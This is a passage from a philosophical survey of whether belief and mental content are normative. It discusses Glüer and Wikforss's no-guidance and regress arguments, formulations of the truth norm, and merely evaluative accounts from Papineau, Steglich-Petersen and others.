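The strong form is the hardest to defend, because it has to explain away the thought that Ann is under requirements because of her beliefs. Laurier and Kazemi show that the constitutive reading can take other forms, but neither explains both why attributions of belief seem to need no non-normative basis and how beliefs impose requirements. Zangwill's weak form avoids Steglich-Petersen's original arguments, but it relies on an exception to Hume's law that Zangwill hasn't explained. Steglich-Petersen hasn't shown that judgements about rationality are non-normative, only that Zangwill can't assume they are normative.

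Even if Zangwill could justify the exception, the word "because" would not be enough to establish his view. A car can be illegally parked because its owner left it on a double yellow line, but the parking laws come from the council, not from the nature of cars or yellow paint. The car's position explains only why the laws apply to it. Someone who holds the merely evaluative reading can likewise say that Ann's beliefs explain why a norm of reasoning applies to her, but that the norm itself comes from somewhere else. To rule this out, Zangwill would have to say what feature of believing produces the norm, and he doesn't do so in his neutral account of the nature of belief.

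## Glüer and Wikforss: the case against norms that define content or belief

Beliefs have contents that are true or false, which is one feature that might produce norms. If Ann believes that today is Sunday when it is Saturday, something seems to have gone wrong simply because of what she believes. Many philosophers conclude that content is normative by nature, or that belief is. Glüer and Wikforss have argued against both conclusions in a series of papers since 2009.

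### Norms that come before content and norms that come after it

Glüer and Wikforss distinguish two ways norms and content could be connected. Content-engendered norms follow from a state's having a content, however it came to have that content. With content-determining norms, a state has its content because the norms are in force. Suppose Ann thinks that it is Sunday. If content engenders norms, then she ought to think this only if it is Sunday, because that is the content of her thought. If norms determine content, then her thought is about Sunday because certain norms apply to it, such as a requirement to conclude from it that tomorrow is Monday. If other norms had applied, it might have been a thought about Saturday.

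This distinction resembles the one between the consequential and constitutive readings, except that it concerns what gives a state its content, not what makes it a belief. A philosopher can also accept norms of both kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meaning and content, which Glüer and Wikforss helped to write, cites Alan Millar's view of language as an example. Millar thinks that words get their meanings from rule-governed practices, so anyone who uses a word with its meaning is committed to using it in certain ways. Glüer and Wikforss reject both kinds of norm, but for different reasons in each case.

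### Boghossian's route from correctness to content

Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, begins with the undisputed claim that it is correct to believe that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest if and only if he did. Boghossian thinks correctness is a matter of what one ought to do, so one ought to believe that Mallory reached the summit only if he did. This doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Boghossian contrasts belief with assertion here, since people can decide to assert what they know to be false and still be making an assertion.

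Allan Gibbard had objected that this reasoning makes every fact normative. If "Mallory reached the summit" is equivalent, just because of what the words mean, to a claim about what one ought to believe, then it is itself a normative claim. Boghossian first gives up half of the equivalence. He holds that one ought to believe only what is true, but not that one ought to believe everything that is true, because nobody could. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because if Mallory reached the summit, it still seems to follow that one may believe that he did, and permissions are normative too.

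Boghossian therefore offers a stricter account, on which an attribution of belief is normative if you can't understand it without understanding that an "ought" follows from it. "Snow is white" entails that snow is white or grass is green, but you can understand that snow is white without having the concept of grass. Similarly, you could understand that Mallory reached the summit without having the concept of an "ought". But Boghossian thinks you can't understand the claim that Ebenezer believes Mallory reached the summit unless you realise that Ebenezer ought to believe it only if it is true.

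So far this claim is only about belief, but other attitudes have contents too. If Ebenezer wants Al Gore to be the next president, his desire will be satisfied if Gore wins, but it doesn't follow that he ought or ought not to have it. If he is only entertaining the thought, no norm limits what he may do with it. The norm therefore seems to come from belief rather than content. Boghossian could still reach a conclusion about content if we can understand what a content is only by understanding its role in belief.

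To support this, Boghossian argues that the concept of desire depends on the concept of belief, but not the other way around. We can imagine a creature that has views about how things are but no wishes about how they should be, while the reverse is much harder to imagine. You can want it to snow only if you believe that it isn't snowing, or aren't sure, so to understand wanting you have to understand believing. Boghossian discusses an apparent counterexample, a man who says that he lives in Aarhus because he wants to, and thinks the man is only expressing satisfaction with his choice and an inclination to stay. Being glad or sad that someone won an election also presupposes believing that they won. Boghossian is less sure about merely entertaining a thought, and leaves it open whether content is normative.

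He adds that naturalists may have the most reason to agree with him about the priority of belief. Some of them hold that a sentence in a person's language of thought means that it is raining if, under ideal conditions, the person would believe the sentence when and only when it was raining. This explains content in terms of belief. But these naturalists usually give a non-normative account of belief, so they can accept that priority and still deny that content is normative.

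There are other doubts about this last step. Developmental psychologists have found that children acquire the concept of desire before the concept of belief, which would be surprising if the first required the second. And even if every attitude concept depends on the concept of belief, the concept of content may not, since understanding what it is for someone to take an attitude to a proposition seems to involve more than understanding what a proposition is. Jeff Speaks reaches the opposite conclusion to Boghossian. He thinks that if belief is normative, this is enough to explain why content appears normative when it isn't.

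### Whether "correct" means more than "true"

Glüer and Wikforss object to an earlier step. The word "correct" has normative and non-normative uses, and dictionaries list both. When we say that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true, we may just be using "correct" to mean "true". We would then be sorting beliefs into two groups without implying that any belief ought to be in one or the other, just as we could sort books by whether they have an even or odd number of pages. Marco would still need to understand that Ebenezer's belief is true only if Mallory reached the summit, but he could understand that without thinking about what Ebenezer ought to believe.

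Some defenders of normative accounts reply with Rosen's distinction between being correct and having the feature that makes something correct. If you say that a pianist played the *Moonlight* Sonata correctly, you mean that her performance had whatever feature makes performances correct, not just that she played a certain series of notes. On this view, truth is the feature that makes beliefs correct, but calling a belief correct says more about it than calling it true.

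Glüer and Wikforss answer that this shows only that a normative notion of correctness is possible. The normative and non-normative notions sort beliefs in exactly the same way, so defenders still have to explain why a theory of content needs the normative one.

The best evidence that a norm is involved may come from comparing belief with supposition. If Ann supposes that it is Sunday when it is Saturday, her supposition is false, but she hasn't made a mistake. If she believes it, she has made a mistake. "True" and "false" apply to the contents in both cases, so they don't capture this difference. But the comparison again suggests that the norm comes from belief, and an opponent can reply that a false belief counts as a mistake only because of what people want from their beliefs.

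### Three ways to write the truth norm

Suppose that there is a norm connecting belief with truth. It ought to be possible to say what it is. With B for "Ann believes that", O for "it ought to be that" and M for "it may be that", in the sense of permission, the main candidates are:

- "If and only if": Ann ought to believe p if and only if p is true. In symbols, O(Bp) ↔ p.
- "Only if": Ann ought to believe p only if p is true. In symbols, O(Bp) → p.
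- "May": Ann may believe p if and only if p is true. In symbols, M(Bp) ↔ p.

The "if and only if" form again requires Ann to believe every truth. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi found another problem with it, which would remain even if Ann had unlimited memory. Some truths are blindspots, meaning that a particular person can't believe them truly. Suppose it is raining, but Ann has the curtains drawn and doesn't believe that it is. Then "It is raining and Ann doesn't believe that it is raining" is true, so the norm requires her to believe it. She can't comply, because she would have to believe that it is raining, and that would make the second half false.

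If we give the "ought" wide scope, Ann ought to be such that she believes p if and only if p is true. She could then comply in the case of the rain by opening the curtains. Once she believed that it was raining, the awkward proposition would be false, and she would not need to believe it. But Bykvist and Hattiangadi point out that there are truths a person can neither believe nor make false. A truth of arithmetic too long for anyone to grasp would be an example.

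The "only if" form, which Boghossian uses, avoids these demands, but as Bykvist and Hattiangadi observe, it doesn't forbid anything, so Ann can't violate it. Perhaps people who use this form mean that if p is false, Ann ought not to believe p. That would be a prohibition, but she could comply with it by having no beliefs.

The "may" form, which Whiting defends, includes this prohibition, because if Ann isn't permitted to believe p, she ought not to believe it. It also permits her to believe any truth without requiring her to. Blindspots are still awkward for it, because Ann could be permitted to believe that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is, but would lose this permission by using it. This is less serious than an obligation nobody could meet, since it isn't wrong to leave a permission unused.

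Bykvist and Hattiangadi also raise a more serious objection, that the "may" form is too weak to explain other norms for belief. If Ann is considering what day it is and has conclusive evidence that it is Saturday, it seems she ought to believe it. But a norm that only permits true beliefs and forbids false ones never requires her to believe anything. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, raise a related doubt about whether norms can explain what Nishi Shah calls transparency, the fact that people settle whether to believe something by settling whether it is true.

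According to Fassio's *Belief, Correctness and Normativity* (2011), these difficulties led Bykvist and Hattiangadi to argue that no claim about what one ought to believe captures what it is for a belief to be correct. Their conclusion doesn't follow just from the failure of a few formulas, since people can know that they ought to keep their promises without being able to list all the exceptions. But the failures are a problem for Boghossian. If Marco has to understand the norm to understand what it is to believe something, it is odd that specialists find the norm so hard to state.

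### A norm that comes too late

Glüer and Wikforss's best-known objection applies even if someone can formulate the truth norm correctly. Suppose Ann tries to use the norm to decide whether to believe that the library is open. According to the norm, she ought to believe that it is open if it is open, and that it is shut if it is shut, so she has to find out which it is. She telephones, the librarian answers, and Ann concludes that the library is open. She can now work out that she ought to believe this, but she already does. If nobody had answered and she had concluded that the library was shut, she would also have held that belief before she could work out that she ought to.

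The rule that one should take an umbrella if it is raining can influence what Ann does, because she still has to decide whether to take the umbrella after she finds out that it is raining. But when she finds out whether the library is open, she has already formed a belief about it, so it is too late for the truth norm to help her form that belief.

Ann also cannot use the norm to correct her mistakes. Suppose the library is shut and the librarian is only there to deal with a leak. Ann's belief then breaches the norm, but if she applies the norm as carefully as she can, she will conclude that she has complied with it. Glüer and Wikforss say that the norm helps her no more than an oracle that answered every question by telling her to work it out herself.

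This doesn't show that the norm is invalid. Boghossian admits that people can't always tell how to obey it, and compares it with the rule that one ought to buy low and sell high. The comparison is imperfect, because an investor who discovers that a price is low can still decide whether to buy, but it shows that a standard can be worth having even if it doesn't help when you most want advice. The no-guidance argument therefore targets a more specific view, that a state is a belief only if the truth norm guides the person in forming it.

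In *The No Guidance Argument*, Steglich-Petersen thinks the argument fails even against this view, although he agrees with Glüer and Wikforss that belief isn't essentially normative. In an earlier exchange, he accused them of confusing the condition in a norm with a person's belief that the condition holds. You have to form a belief about the weather to follow the rule about umbrellas, but the rule still concerns rain, not beliefs about rain. Glüer and Wikforss replied that they had instead meant that the truth norm can't influence the formation of a belief if one has to form the belief before applying the norm.

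Steglich-Petersen answers that a norm can guide someone by leading her to different beliefs from those she would form under another norm. If Ann instead followed a norm on which she ought to believe whatever is pleasant to believe, she would consider how pleasant it would be to believe that the library was open, and would have no reason to telephone. If she then became convinced of the truth norm, she would pay attention to different things and often end up with different beliefs. She would know that she needed to find out whether the library was open, though the norm wouldn't help her do so.

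In 2015, Glüer and Wikforss replied that this is too wide to be recognisable as an ordinary notion of guidance by a norm. They added that it remains unclear how one could use the truth norm to settle whether it, rather than some rival, is the right norm for belief. They are right about that, because if Ann is torn between believing what is true and believing what is pleasant, she can't decide by consulting the truth norm, just as she couldn't decide whether to obey the council by reading its bylaws.

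Steglich-Petersen could say that the norm guides Ann once she accepts it, whatever persuaded her to. But then it matters whether people could follow a different norm. He doubts that anyone could form a belief directly in response to the pleasantness norm, and suggests that they might produce the belief by artificial means. If artificial means are the only way people can ignore the truth when they consider what to believe, Ann's concern with the truth may just be part of how belief works, and not a result of her accepting a norm.

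Another reply is that the truth norm guides people indirectly, through norms about evidence. Ann can notice that her newspaper is dated Saturday before she has decided what day it is, so a norm of believing what the evidence supports can influence what she then believes. Boghossian thinks that such norms get their point from the truth norm. In *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations*, Swindlehurst calls this arguably the most plausible reply to the no-guidance argument. But it works only if norms of evidence can guide belief, and Glüer and Wikforss have an argument that no norm can guide all belief.

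### The dilemma of regress and idleness

This argument is also their main objection to norms that determine content. It starts from the difference between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it. People put one foot in front of the other when they walk down a corridor. Their behaviour accords with the rule "when walking down a corridor, put one foot in front of the other", but hardly anyone follows such a rule. What is missing, according to Glüer and Wikforss, is that the rule plays no part in motivating them. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

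1. A norm can make Ann's state a belief, or give it its content, only if the norm is in force for her.
2. Suppose that it is in force only if it guides her. Then it must help to motivate her belief that the library is shut.
3. It can do this through reasoning of the following kind. Ann wants to believe what accords with the norm. She thinks that believing that the library is shut accords with it. So she wants to believe that the library is shut.
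4. What Ann thinks in the second step of this reasoning is itself a belief, so the norm must guide that as well. This requires yet another belief, about whether her belief about the norm accords with the norm, and so on without end.
5. Suppose instead that the norm is in force without guiding her. Then her beliefs merely accord with it. We could explain them just as well by describing how she regularly forms beliefs, and the norm would be idle.

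The first horn applies even if all of Ann's reasoning is unconscious, because she would still need infinitely many beliefs before she could have one. The second horn resembles W. V. Quine's worry that rules of language which nobody deliberately adopts may be no more than "an idle label" for regular behaviour.

Swindlehurst tries to stop the regress by appealing to Wittgenstein, who noticed a similar one. If following a rule always involved interpreting it, by replacing one expression of it with another, you would also have to interpret the new expression. Wittgenstein's answer was that someone who has learned to use signposts simply goes where they point, and so follows the rule "blindly". Glüer and Wikforss think that blind rule-following involves no intention to conform to a rule, and therefore can't be distinguished from mere regularity. But Swindlehurst follows John McDowell and Alex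 Miller in taking "blindly" to mean "without interpretation".

Miller had used this idea to answer another regress, due to Boghossian. Suppose you follow the rule of answering emails as soon as they arrive. If following it requires you to infer that you should answer this email now, and inferring is itself following a rule, you need another rule for the inference, and so on. Miller denies that you need to infer anything. You accept the rule and know that an email has arrived, and because of your training you answer it. Swindlehurst says the same about belief. Ann accepts the norm, and her training leads her to form a belief about what it requires without having to apply the norm again.

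This shows that guidance doesn't have to involve endless reasoning. But if accepting the norm and being trained are enough to guide Ann's belief about what the norm requires, they should also be enough to guide her belief about the library, so the belief about the norm seems unnecessary. Swindlehurst's reply also works better for belief than for content. On this account, accepting a norm means having an intentional state whose content includes the norm. If every state gets its content from norms that a person accepts, we need to know how this state got its content. Training Ann to accept another norm would only raise the same question.

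Someone might instead say that being guided only requires responding to reasons. Ann doesn't need any views about norms to do that. She only needs to believe that it is Saturday because of the date on the newspaper, and to be ready to change her mind if she discovers that the paper is last week's. This avoids the regress and is close to Wedgwood's idea of a disposition that is sensitive to defeaters.

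Glüer and Wikforss argue in *Reasons for Belief and Normativity* that people can believe things for reasons without being guided by rules. If you ask me why I believe there is beer in the fridge, it is enough to say that I looked, without citing a rule about seeing and believing. They add that if rule guidance were necessary, small children who couldn't yet think about their own beliefs would have no justified beliefs. So a normativist who requires only responsiveness to reasons escapes the regress but still has to show that a norm is involved. The normativist could reply that "reason" is itself a normative word, but Glüer and Wikforss doubt this too, because they think one proposition is probably a reason to believe another just by being evidence for it.

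Hannah Ginsborg tries to explain meaning in terms of something between accepting a rule and merely having a habit. She thinks that a speaker who means something by a word is disposed both to use it in a certain way and to regard that use as appropriate. The speaker can regard the use as appropriate without first understanding any rule. Miller objects that we can't make sense of regarding a use as appropriate unless the speaker already takes the word to have a meaning or a standard of correctness.

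### Norms that are in force without guiding anyone

Ulf Hlobil defends normativism by denying that the norms have to guide every belief they apply to. *Rules Regresses* also argues that the situation is slightly more complicated than a dilemma between regress and idleness, partly because a norm may be in force for reasons that have nothing to do with guidance. A driver who has never heard of a parking restriction can still owe a fine. The restriction doesn't explain why she parked where she did, but it explains why her car is illegally parked. Similarly, norms might explain why Ann's state is a belief about Sunday without explaining how she came to have it, in which case they would not be idle.

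This is a good answer to the second horn as it stands, because it shows that a norm can explain what something is without explaining how it came about. But it raises the question of what puts the norms in force. The parking restriction is in force because the council passed it, and the councillors already had beliefs and intentions when they did. If norms determine the content of every belief and intention, nobody could have put the first norms in force by deciding to.

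Brandom thinks norms come from people's practice of treating one another's moves as correct or incorrect. He adds that this treatment can itself be correct or incorrect, so there are "norms all the way down". Glüer and Wikforss suspect that this leads to another regress.

Benjamin Jarvis suggests a source of norms for belief that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. A map ought to represent the land correctly because that is what maps are for, and beliefs may be for representing the world too. This "ought" applies to the map or the belief rather than to a person, so it need not guide anyone, and it doesn't matter whether anyone can comply with it. But maps have their purpose because people make and use them. If beliefs have theirs because of evolution, an opponent can ask whether saying what beliefs ought to do adds anything to describing what they evolved to do.

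The encyclopedia entry concludes that norms might be able to determine content only if they are in force quite independently of thinkers' attitudes. *Meaning Still Not Normative* (2020) similarly objects that normativists about meaning who say norms are for assessing speakers, not guiding them, have no plausible account of what makes the assessment appropriate. Hlobil's defence therefore shows that guidance isn't necessary, but it doesn't explain where the norms come from.

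### Whether the attack reaches Zangwill

Zangwill's norms also apply whether or not anyone follows them, but they escape the no-guidance argument because they relate attitudes to one another. Ann can notice that she believes both that today is Sunday and that if today is Sunday, the library is shut, without having asked herself whether the library is shut. The requirement to draw the conclusion or change one of those two beliefs can then influence what she believes next.

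The regress doesn't affect Zangwill either, because he requires only that believers be subject to norms. Idle norms aren't a problem for his weak form, since on it the belief explains the norm, and he doesn't use norms to explain how a belief gets its content. His earlier, strong form is more vulnerable. If having a belief consists in being subject to requirements, the requirements can't come from the belief, and Zangwill would have to say what else puts them in force.

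The objection that "correct" might just mean "true" has a counterpart that does apply to Zangwill's view. The logical principles that seem to tell people how to think may be only about truth. Modus ponens, for example, concerns propositions and would hold even if there were no thinkers. Glüer and Wikforss find this idea in Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, who wrote of "laws of truth". They interpret Frege as thinking that one can derive rules for thinking from these laws, but that the rules are instrumental, in that reasoning in accordance with modus ponens helps if you want to believe what is true. They suggest that evidence can likewise make a proposition probable without implying that anyone ought to believe it.

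Glüer and Wikforss agree with Davidson that beliefs have to fit the pattern of evidence to some degree to be beliefs at all, so there are limits on how a person's beliefs can be related. But they regard this as a fact about what beliefs are, not as a requirement on believers.

Hattiangadi, in *Is Logic Normative?*, thinks Glüer and Wikforss have misread Frege. He wrote that prescriptions about thinking and judging follow from the laws of truth, and compared the role of "true" in logic with that of "good" in ethics. Glüer and Wikforss can reply that he meant instrumental prescriptions, but the passages Hattiangadi quotes don't mention any goal. She still agrees with them that logic isn't normative. She asks whether someone could fully understand what it is for an argument to be valid and still deny that its validity has any particular consequence for what people ought to believe. If so, the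 norm isn't part of the concept of validity.

Her main examples concern the narrow-scope principle that anyone who believes the premises of a valid argument ought to believe its conclusion. "Today is Sunday" entails that today is Sunday or the moon is made of cheese, and one can keep adding alternatives indefinitely. Gilbert Harman understood validity but denied that people ought to clutter their minds with such conclusions. John Broome pointed out that every proposition follows from itself, so the principle implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the principle also implies that anyone with contradictory beliefs ought to believe everything.

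These examples don't refute Zangwill, who derives requirements from the nature of attitudes and not from the concept of validity. He can also say that other considerations, such as the need to keep one's mind free of clutter, outweigh some of these requirements. But he would then have to accept that Ann's belief that it is Sunday counts to some extent in favour of believing that either it is Sunday or the moon is made of cheese. If he denies this, he needs to explain why the nature of her belief produces a requirement to reason by modus ponens but not one to add pointless alternatives. The difference is easier to explain if logical principles are laws of truth. Someone deciding whether to set out for the library will find the first inference useful but gains nothing from the second.

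## The merely evaluative view and what it has to explain

If logical principles are only laws of truth, they don't by themselves explain why Ann ought to revise her beliefs. Someone who holds the merely evaluative reading looks for the explanation in the value of true beliefs to Ann or to other people. On this reading, it is also unsurprising that people judge beliefs, since people can judge almost anything they can compare with a standard.

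A thermometer that reads fifteen degrees in a room at twenty is wrong, and one that is usually wrong is a bad thermometer. But nobody thinks the mercury ought to rise in the way a person ought to keep a promise. If the thermometer is forgotten in a drawer, its reading is still wrong, but nobody has any reason to do anything about it. A thing can be judged this way even if it has no purpose. Trees don't grow rings to keep records, but the rings are a poor record of a tree's age if it grew none in a year of drought.

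Ann's belief that today is Sunday is correct if it is Sunday and incorrect if it isn't, which tells us little about the nature of belief. However, people criticise Ann in a way they would never criticise a thermometer, and she can respond by changing her mind. The merely evaluative reading has to explain where the standards behind this criticism get their authority.

### Value from outside belief

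In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) accepts that many claims about what people ought to believe are true, but argues that these truths all derive from moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic value. For example, doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, and Papineau has a personal reason to get Tottenham Hotspur's fixtures right. Drivers ought to be careful, but nobody concludes that there is a special "automotive" kind of norm, and Papineau sees no more need for a special kind for belief.

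In his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (1999, with Tanney), Papineau compares truth with the speed of a car. If you want your car to go fast, you ought to tune it well, but speed itself is a purely descriptive property. He first thought that such an "ought" followed from what a person wants and what would achieve it. John Broome persuaded him that the "ought" applies only to the whole conditional "if you want speed, you tune the car", so we can't conclude from your wanting speed that you ought to tune the car. In the later paper, Papineau makes the "ought" depend on what is valuable, not on what anyone happens to value. This is an improvement, because a doctor who doesn't care whether a treatment works still ought to find out.

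An obvious objection is that something has gone wrong whenever a person believes a falsehood, even if no value of these kinds is at stake. Papineau prefers to deny this. He thinks there is nothing wrong with having a false belief about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria if you never mention it or act on it. Someone might reply that people constantly pass their beliefs on, so everyone has a standing duty to avoid error. But this wouldn't apply to a person marooned for life on a desert island.

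His more contentious example is John, who comes from a family in which an untreatable cancer is common. John has the cancer, but he feels well and is so confident of his health that he doesn't take a simple test. His false belief spares him distress and harms nobody. Papineau says that John has done nothing wrong, though he agrees that we would call the belief unjustified. He compares calling a belief justified with calling a chess move the best one. Moving your queen may be your best move, but if you don't care about winning, and winning would badly upset your opponent, it doesn't follow that you ought to do it. Calling the move "best" presupposes that winning is worthwhile, just as calling a belief "justified" presupposes that avoiding error is worthwhile.

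Papineau also asks how a special norm of belief could compete with other considerations. If John's carelessness is a wrong of its own kind, it should count against the distress he avoids. But how much distress would it take to outweigh one false belief? Once we set aside any harm an error might do, it is hard to see what would make one error worse than another. A defender might answer that the two kinds of norm don't share a scale, just as a poem can break the rules of the sonnet and be a better poem for it. But the rules of the sonnet don't settle what a poet ought to write, so accepting this answer concedes most of Papineau's point.

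John avoids evidence but doesn't defy it, so a harder case would be one in which he had read the test results and still believed that he was well. Papineau grants that people may be unable to ignore evidence they already have, but denies that this creates an obligation. He compares it with blinking. You would blink when something flew at your eye even if you were in no danger and could win a valuable bet by not blinking, but it wouldn't be true that you ought to blink.

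Defenders of the constitutive reading will object that Papineau takes the existence of beliefs for granted before asking what they are worth. If a state must be subject to a truth norm to be a belief at all, there are no beliefs without the norm. Papineau replies by imagining "schmelievers", whose states arise from perception and guide their actions just as beliefs do, but who have no general rule that these states should be true. Even if our concept of belief excluded schmelievers, he says, this would only be a fact about how we classify people, and wouldn't show that they were doing anything wrong when they made harmless mistakes. They could still take care when mistakes mattered.

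This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a believer must accept the truth norm or be sensitive to it. It is weaker against Zangwill, who requires only that norms apply to believers. Papineau can even accept that the truth norm necessarily applies to every believer, as long as its force comes from some familiar value. He objects that those who say its force comes from belief itself are merely asserting what he denies unless they explain why it does.

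### Requirements as advice for reaching the truth

Papineau is mainly concerned with truth, but Ann's lapse is in how her beliefs fit together. Steglich-Petersen's proposal covers this kind of failure too. On his view, belief aims at truth, and rational requirements are advice about how to achieve that aim, like a recipe for bread. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains this kind of aim by comparing believing with concealing. You are concealing a present only if your goal is that someone won't find it. Similarly, on this account, part of believing something is having the goal of holding on to the attitude only if it is true, or having a cognitive system with that function.

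A person who believes both p and not-p is then certain to miss the target at least once. Ann's case is a little different, since she can lack a belief about the library without being wrong about anything. But if she wants to know whether to set out, and her premises are true, she can easily find out by drawing the conclusion.

McHugh and Whiting doubt that an aim is enough to produce a norm. Some aims are abhorrent, and having such an aim gives nobody a reason to pursue it. If truth is different because it is worth having, then its worth produces the norm and the aim plays no part in the explanation. Nor is it enough that truth makes a belief good of its kind, since a nuclear bomb can be good of its kind without giving anyone a reason to acquire it. This is a serious difficulty for philosophers such as David Velleman, who think that the aim of belief generates a norm of correctness. The merely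 evaluative reading avoids it, because on that reading the worth of true beliefs is meant to produce the norm.

A harder problem is that evidence seems to bear on beliefs a person doesn't have. A forecast of rain is a reason for Ann not to believe that tomorrow will be fine, even if she has no interest in the weather and no goal of believing the truth about it. McHugh and Whiting report Steglich-Petersen's answer that evidence gives someone a reason to believe a proposition only if she has a reason to form a belief about the matter. They expect many philosophers to dislike this answer. Ann doesn't seem to be at fault for having no opinion about tomorrow's weather. It is less clear what the account implies if she has no reason to form an opinion but forms one anyway, against the forecast. Like Papineau, Steglich-Petersen may have to say that some baseless beliefs violate only a standard that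 the person has no reason to meet.

José Zalabardo objects instead to the claim that aiming at truth is part of what belief is. If scientists discovered that nothing in our minds regulated our beliefs for truth, he thinks we would say that we had learned something surprising about our beliefs, not that we had none. McHugh and Whiting point out that this situation would be strange, since the states would guide behaviour as beliefs do even though truth-directed processes had no influence on them. Intuitions about such a remote case are weak evidence, and the merely evaluative reading requires only that people generally want the truth, or have reason to, not that the aim be essential to belief.

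### Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent

Broome and Niko Kolodny doubt that there is always a reason to do what rationality requires. Way's *The Normativity of Rationality*, an introduction to this debate, explains the problem with a requirement on intentions. Rationality forbids intending an end and believing that some means is necessary for it while not intending the means. Suppose you intend to get a job and believe you can get it only by assassinating your main rival. You could comply with the requirement by intending to assassinate your rival, but that needn't help you do anything else you ought to do. So coherence isn't always useful. It isn't necessary for being an agent either, since people are often incoherent and remain agents.

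Kolodny disputes the replies that the disposition to be coherent is useful in the long run and that nobody could have beliefs and intentions without it. Even if one of these claims is true, it gives people a reason to have the disposition, not a reason to be coherent on every occasion. Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood suspect that Kolodny and Broome are wrong to look for reasons outside rationality, because the reasons to be rational may be internal to it, as the reasons to be moral may be internal to morality. But we can usually say what the moral reasons are. For example, you should send your friend a postcard because you promised to. It is much harder to say what comparable reason Ann has to make her beliefs fit together, and Kolodny finds it "outlandish" to rank such "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

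Broome concludes only that the question is open. He points out that a requirement can exist without giving anyone a reason to comply. Catholicism requires people not to eat meat on Fridays, and freemasonry requires people to roll up a trouser leg, but you can accept that they require these things and deny that anyone has a reason to do them. Rationality might be another source of such requirements. Way objects that the rules of freemasonry are contingent and learned by experience, whereas rational requirements seem to be necessary and knowable a priori.

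Kolodny's alternative is that incoherence is only a sign of some other fault. The evidence can't support p over not-p and also support not-p over p. So anyone who believes both p and not-p has at least one belief without sufficient evidence, and the fault lies with that belief, not with the combination. This works less well for intentions. You might intend to finish your grading tonight and also intend to watch a film, while believing that you can't do both. Either plan would be fine by itself and your belief may be well founded, so the fault does seem to lie with the combination. Kolodny suggests that if you have sufficient evidence that you can't do both, you shouldn't intend both. But Way notes that even if you believe this only out of undue pessimism, having both intentions still seems wrong in a way that the unfounded belief doesn't explain.

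These doubts help the merely evaluative reading chiefly against Zangwill, whose norms are all requirements of coherence. If Ann has no reason to be coherent, she ought to satisfy such a requirement only in the sense in which a freemason ought to roll up a trouser leg, even if the requirement comes from the nature of her beliefs. The doubts don't count against norms of evidence. Kolodny relies on these norms to explain what is wrong with contradictory beliefs, and an opponent can claim that they are the norms that define belief. So the merely evaluative reading also needs something like Papineau's account of why people ought to follow the evidence.

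### Having a concept and reasoning well with it

Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, opposes the idea that psychology needs value judgements that the natural sciences can do without. On the view he rejects, you can't establish that someone thinks fish sleep without judging how good or rational the person is, though you can establish whether fish sleep without any such judgement.

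Rey separates competence with a concept from rational performance, much as linguists separate knowing a language from speaking it well on a given day. The students who rated Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller had the concept "and" but reasoned badly with it. Rey allows that some connections between concepts, perhaps including the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried", may hold for anyone who has those concepts. But he treats these connections as facts about meaning that a theory of the mind's vocabulary would describe, not as norms of good reasoning.

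This separation makes it easy to accept the discouraging results of experiments on reasoning. Bergamaschi Ganapini (2017) mentions in *Reasoning, Belief and the Quest for Truth* that some philosophers think the errors people make in these experiments show a defect in their underlying ability to reason, not just occasional lapses. If that is right, masking and distraction won't explain the errors away. On Rey's view, people could be poor reasoners by nature and still have all the concepts we ordinarily credit them with.

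However, Rey has to say what competence consists in. A person who had no tendency to infer anything from "p and q" would hardly have the concept "and", and the inferences that seem most necessary for having it are also good ones. He can reply that we can include an inference in a theory of competence without including the fact that it is good, just as we can describe how people keep their balance when walking without recommending it. This is plausible for "and", though Wedgwood would say that the reply runs into difficulty once the theory has to cover defeaters. Rey's distinction also concerns what people think about, so it leaves open what makes a state a belief that fish sleep rather than a hope that they do.

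### A role that might bring norms with it

Bergamaschi Ganapini answers that to believe a proposition is to be disposed to use it as a default premise in reasoning. If Ann merely supposes that it is Sunday, she will reason from this only while the exercise lasts, but if she believes it, she will rely on it without that restriction, whether she is planning lunch or wondering about the trains.

Bergamaschi Ganapini uses this account to show how a norm could apply to every belief without defining belief. Paul Horwich pointed out that killing, like pleasure, may have normative implications without being normative in its nature. She suggests that a norm of belief might similarly result from belief's role in reasoning and the goal of reasoning. The norm would then hold necessarily, and for belief alone, without being part of belief's essence.

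She thinks the goal of reasoning is to reach a conclusion that sufficient reasons support. This explains why you can't simply decide what to believe. In her example, a demon promises to make you happy forever if you come to believe that Napoleon spent his whole life in New York. You may long to believe it, but you can't reach the belief by reasoning, because you would be adding a claim to your stock of premises that you had no grounds to rely on.

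An opponent will notice that "reasons" is a normative word, and Bergamaschi Ganapini doesn't claim that the role of belief in reasoning is purely descriptive. Laurier's distinction between force and subject-matter helps here. If Ann's goal is to reach well-supported conclusions, that is a fact about her psychology, even though describing the goal requires a normative word. It doesn't follow that she ought to have that goal. But a theory of belief that needs the word "reasons" is still closer to Wedgwood's than to Papineau's.

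In a later paper, *Against normativism about mental attitudes* (2021), Bergamaschi Ganapini attacks a key argument for the view that norms define attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on meaning and content, which she helped to write, cites this paper in support of a further challenge, that beliefs can be judged by several standards at once. If someone accuses Ann's oldest friend of stealing library books, loyalty may count against believing it even when the evidence is fairly strong. If moral or practical considerations can outweigh the evidence, truth may be what makes a belief correct without settling what a person ought to believe all things considered. But many philosophers deny that loyalty can be a reason for belief, because they think nobody can believe something for that sort of reason.

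### The argument from transparency

The strongest argument for a truth norm, which Nishi Shah developed partly with Velleman, is based on what Shah calls transparency. Suppose Ann asks herself whether to believe that the library is open. She will immediately find herself asking whether it is open. Believing that it is might cheer her up, but she can't treat this as a reason for believing it.

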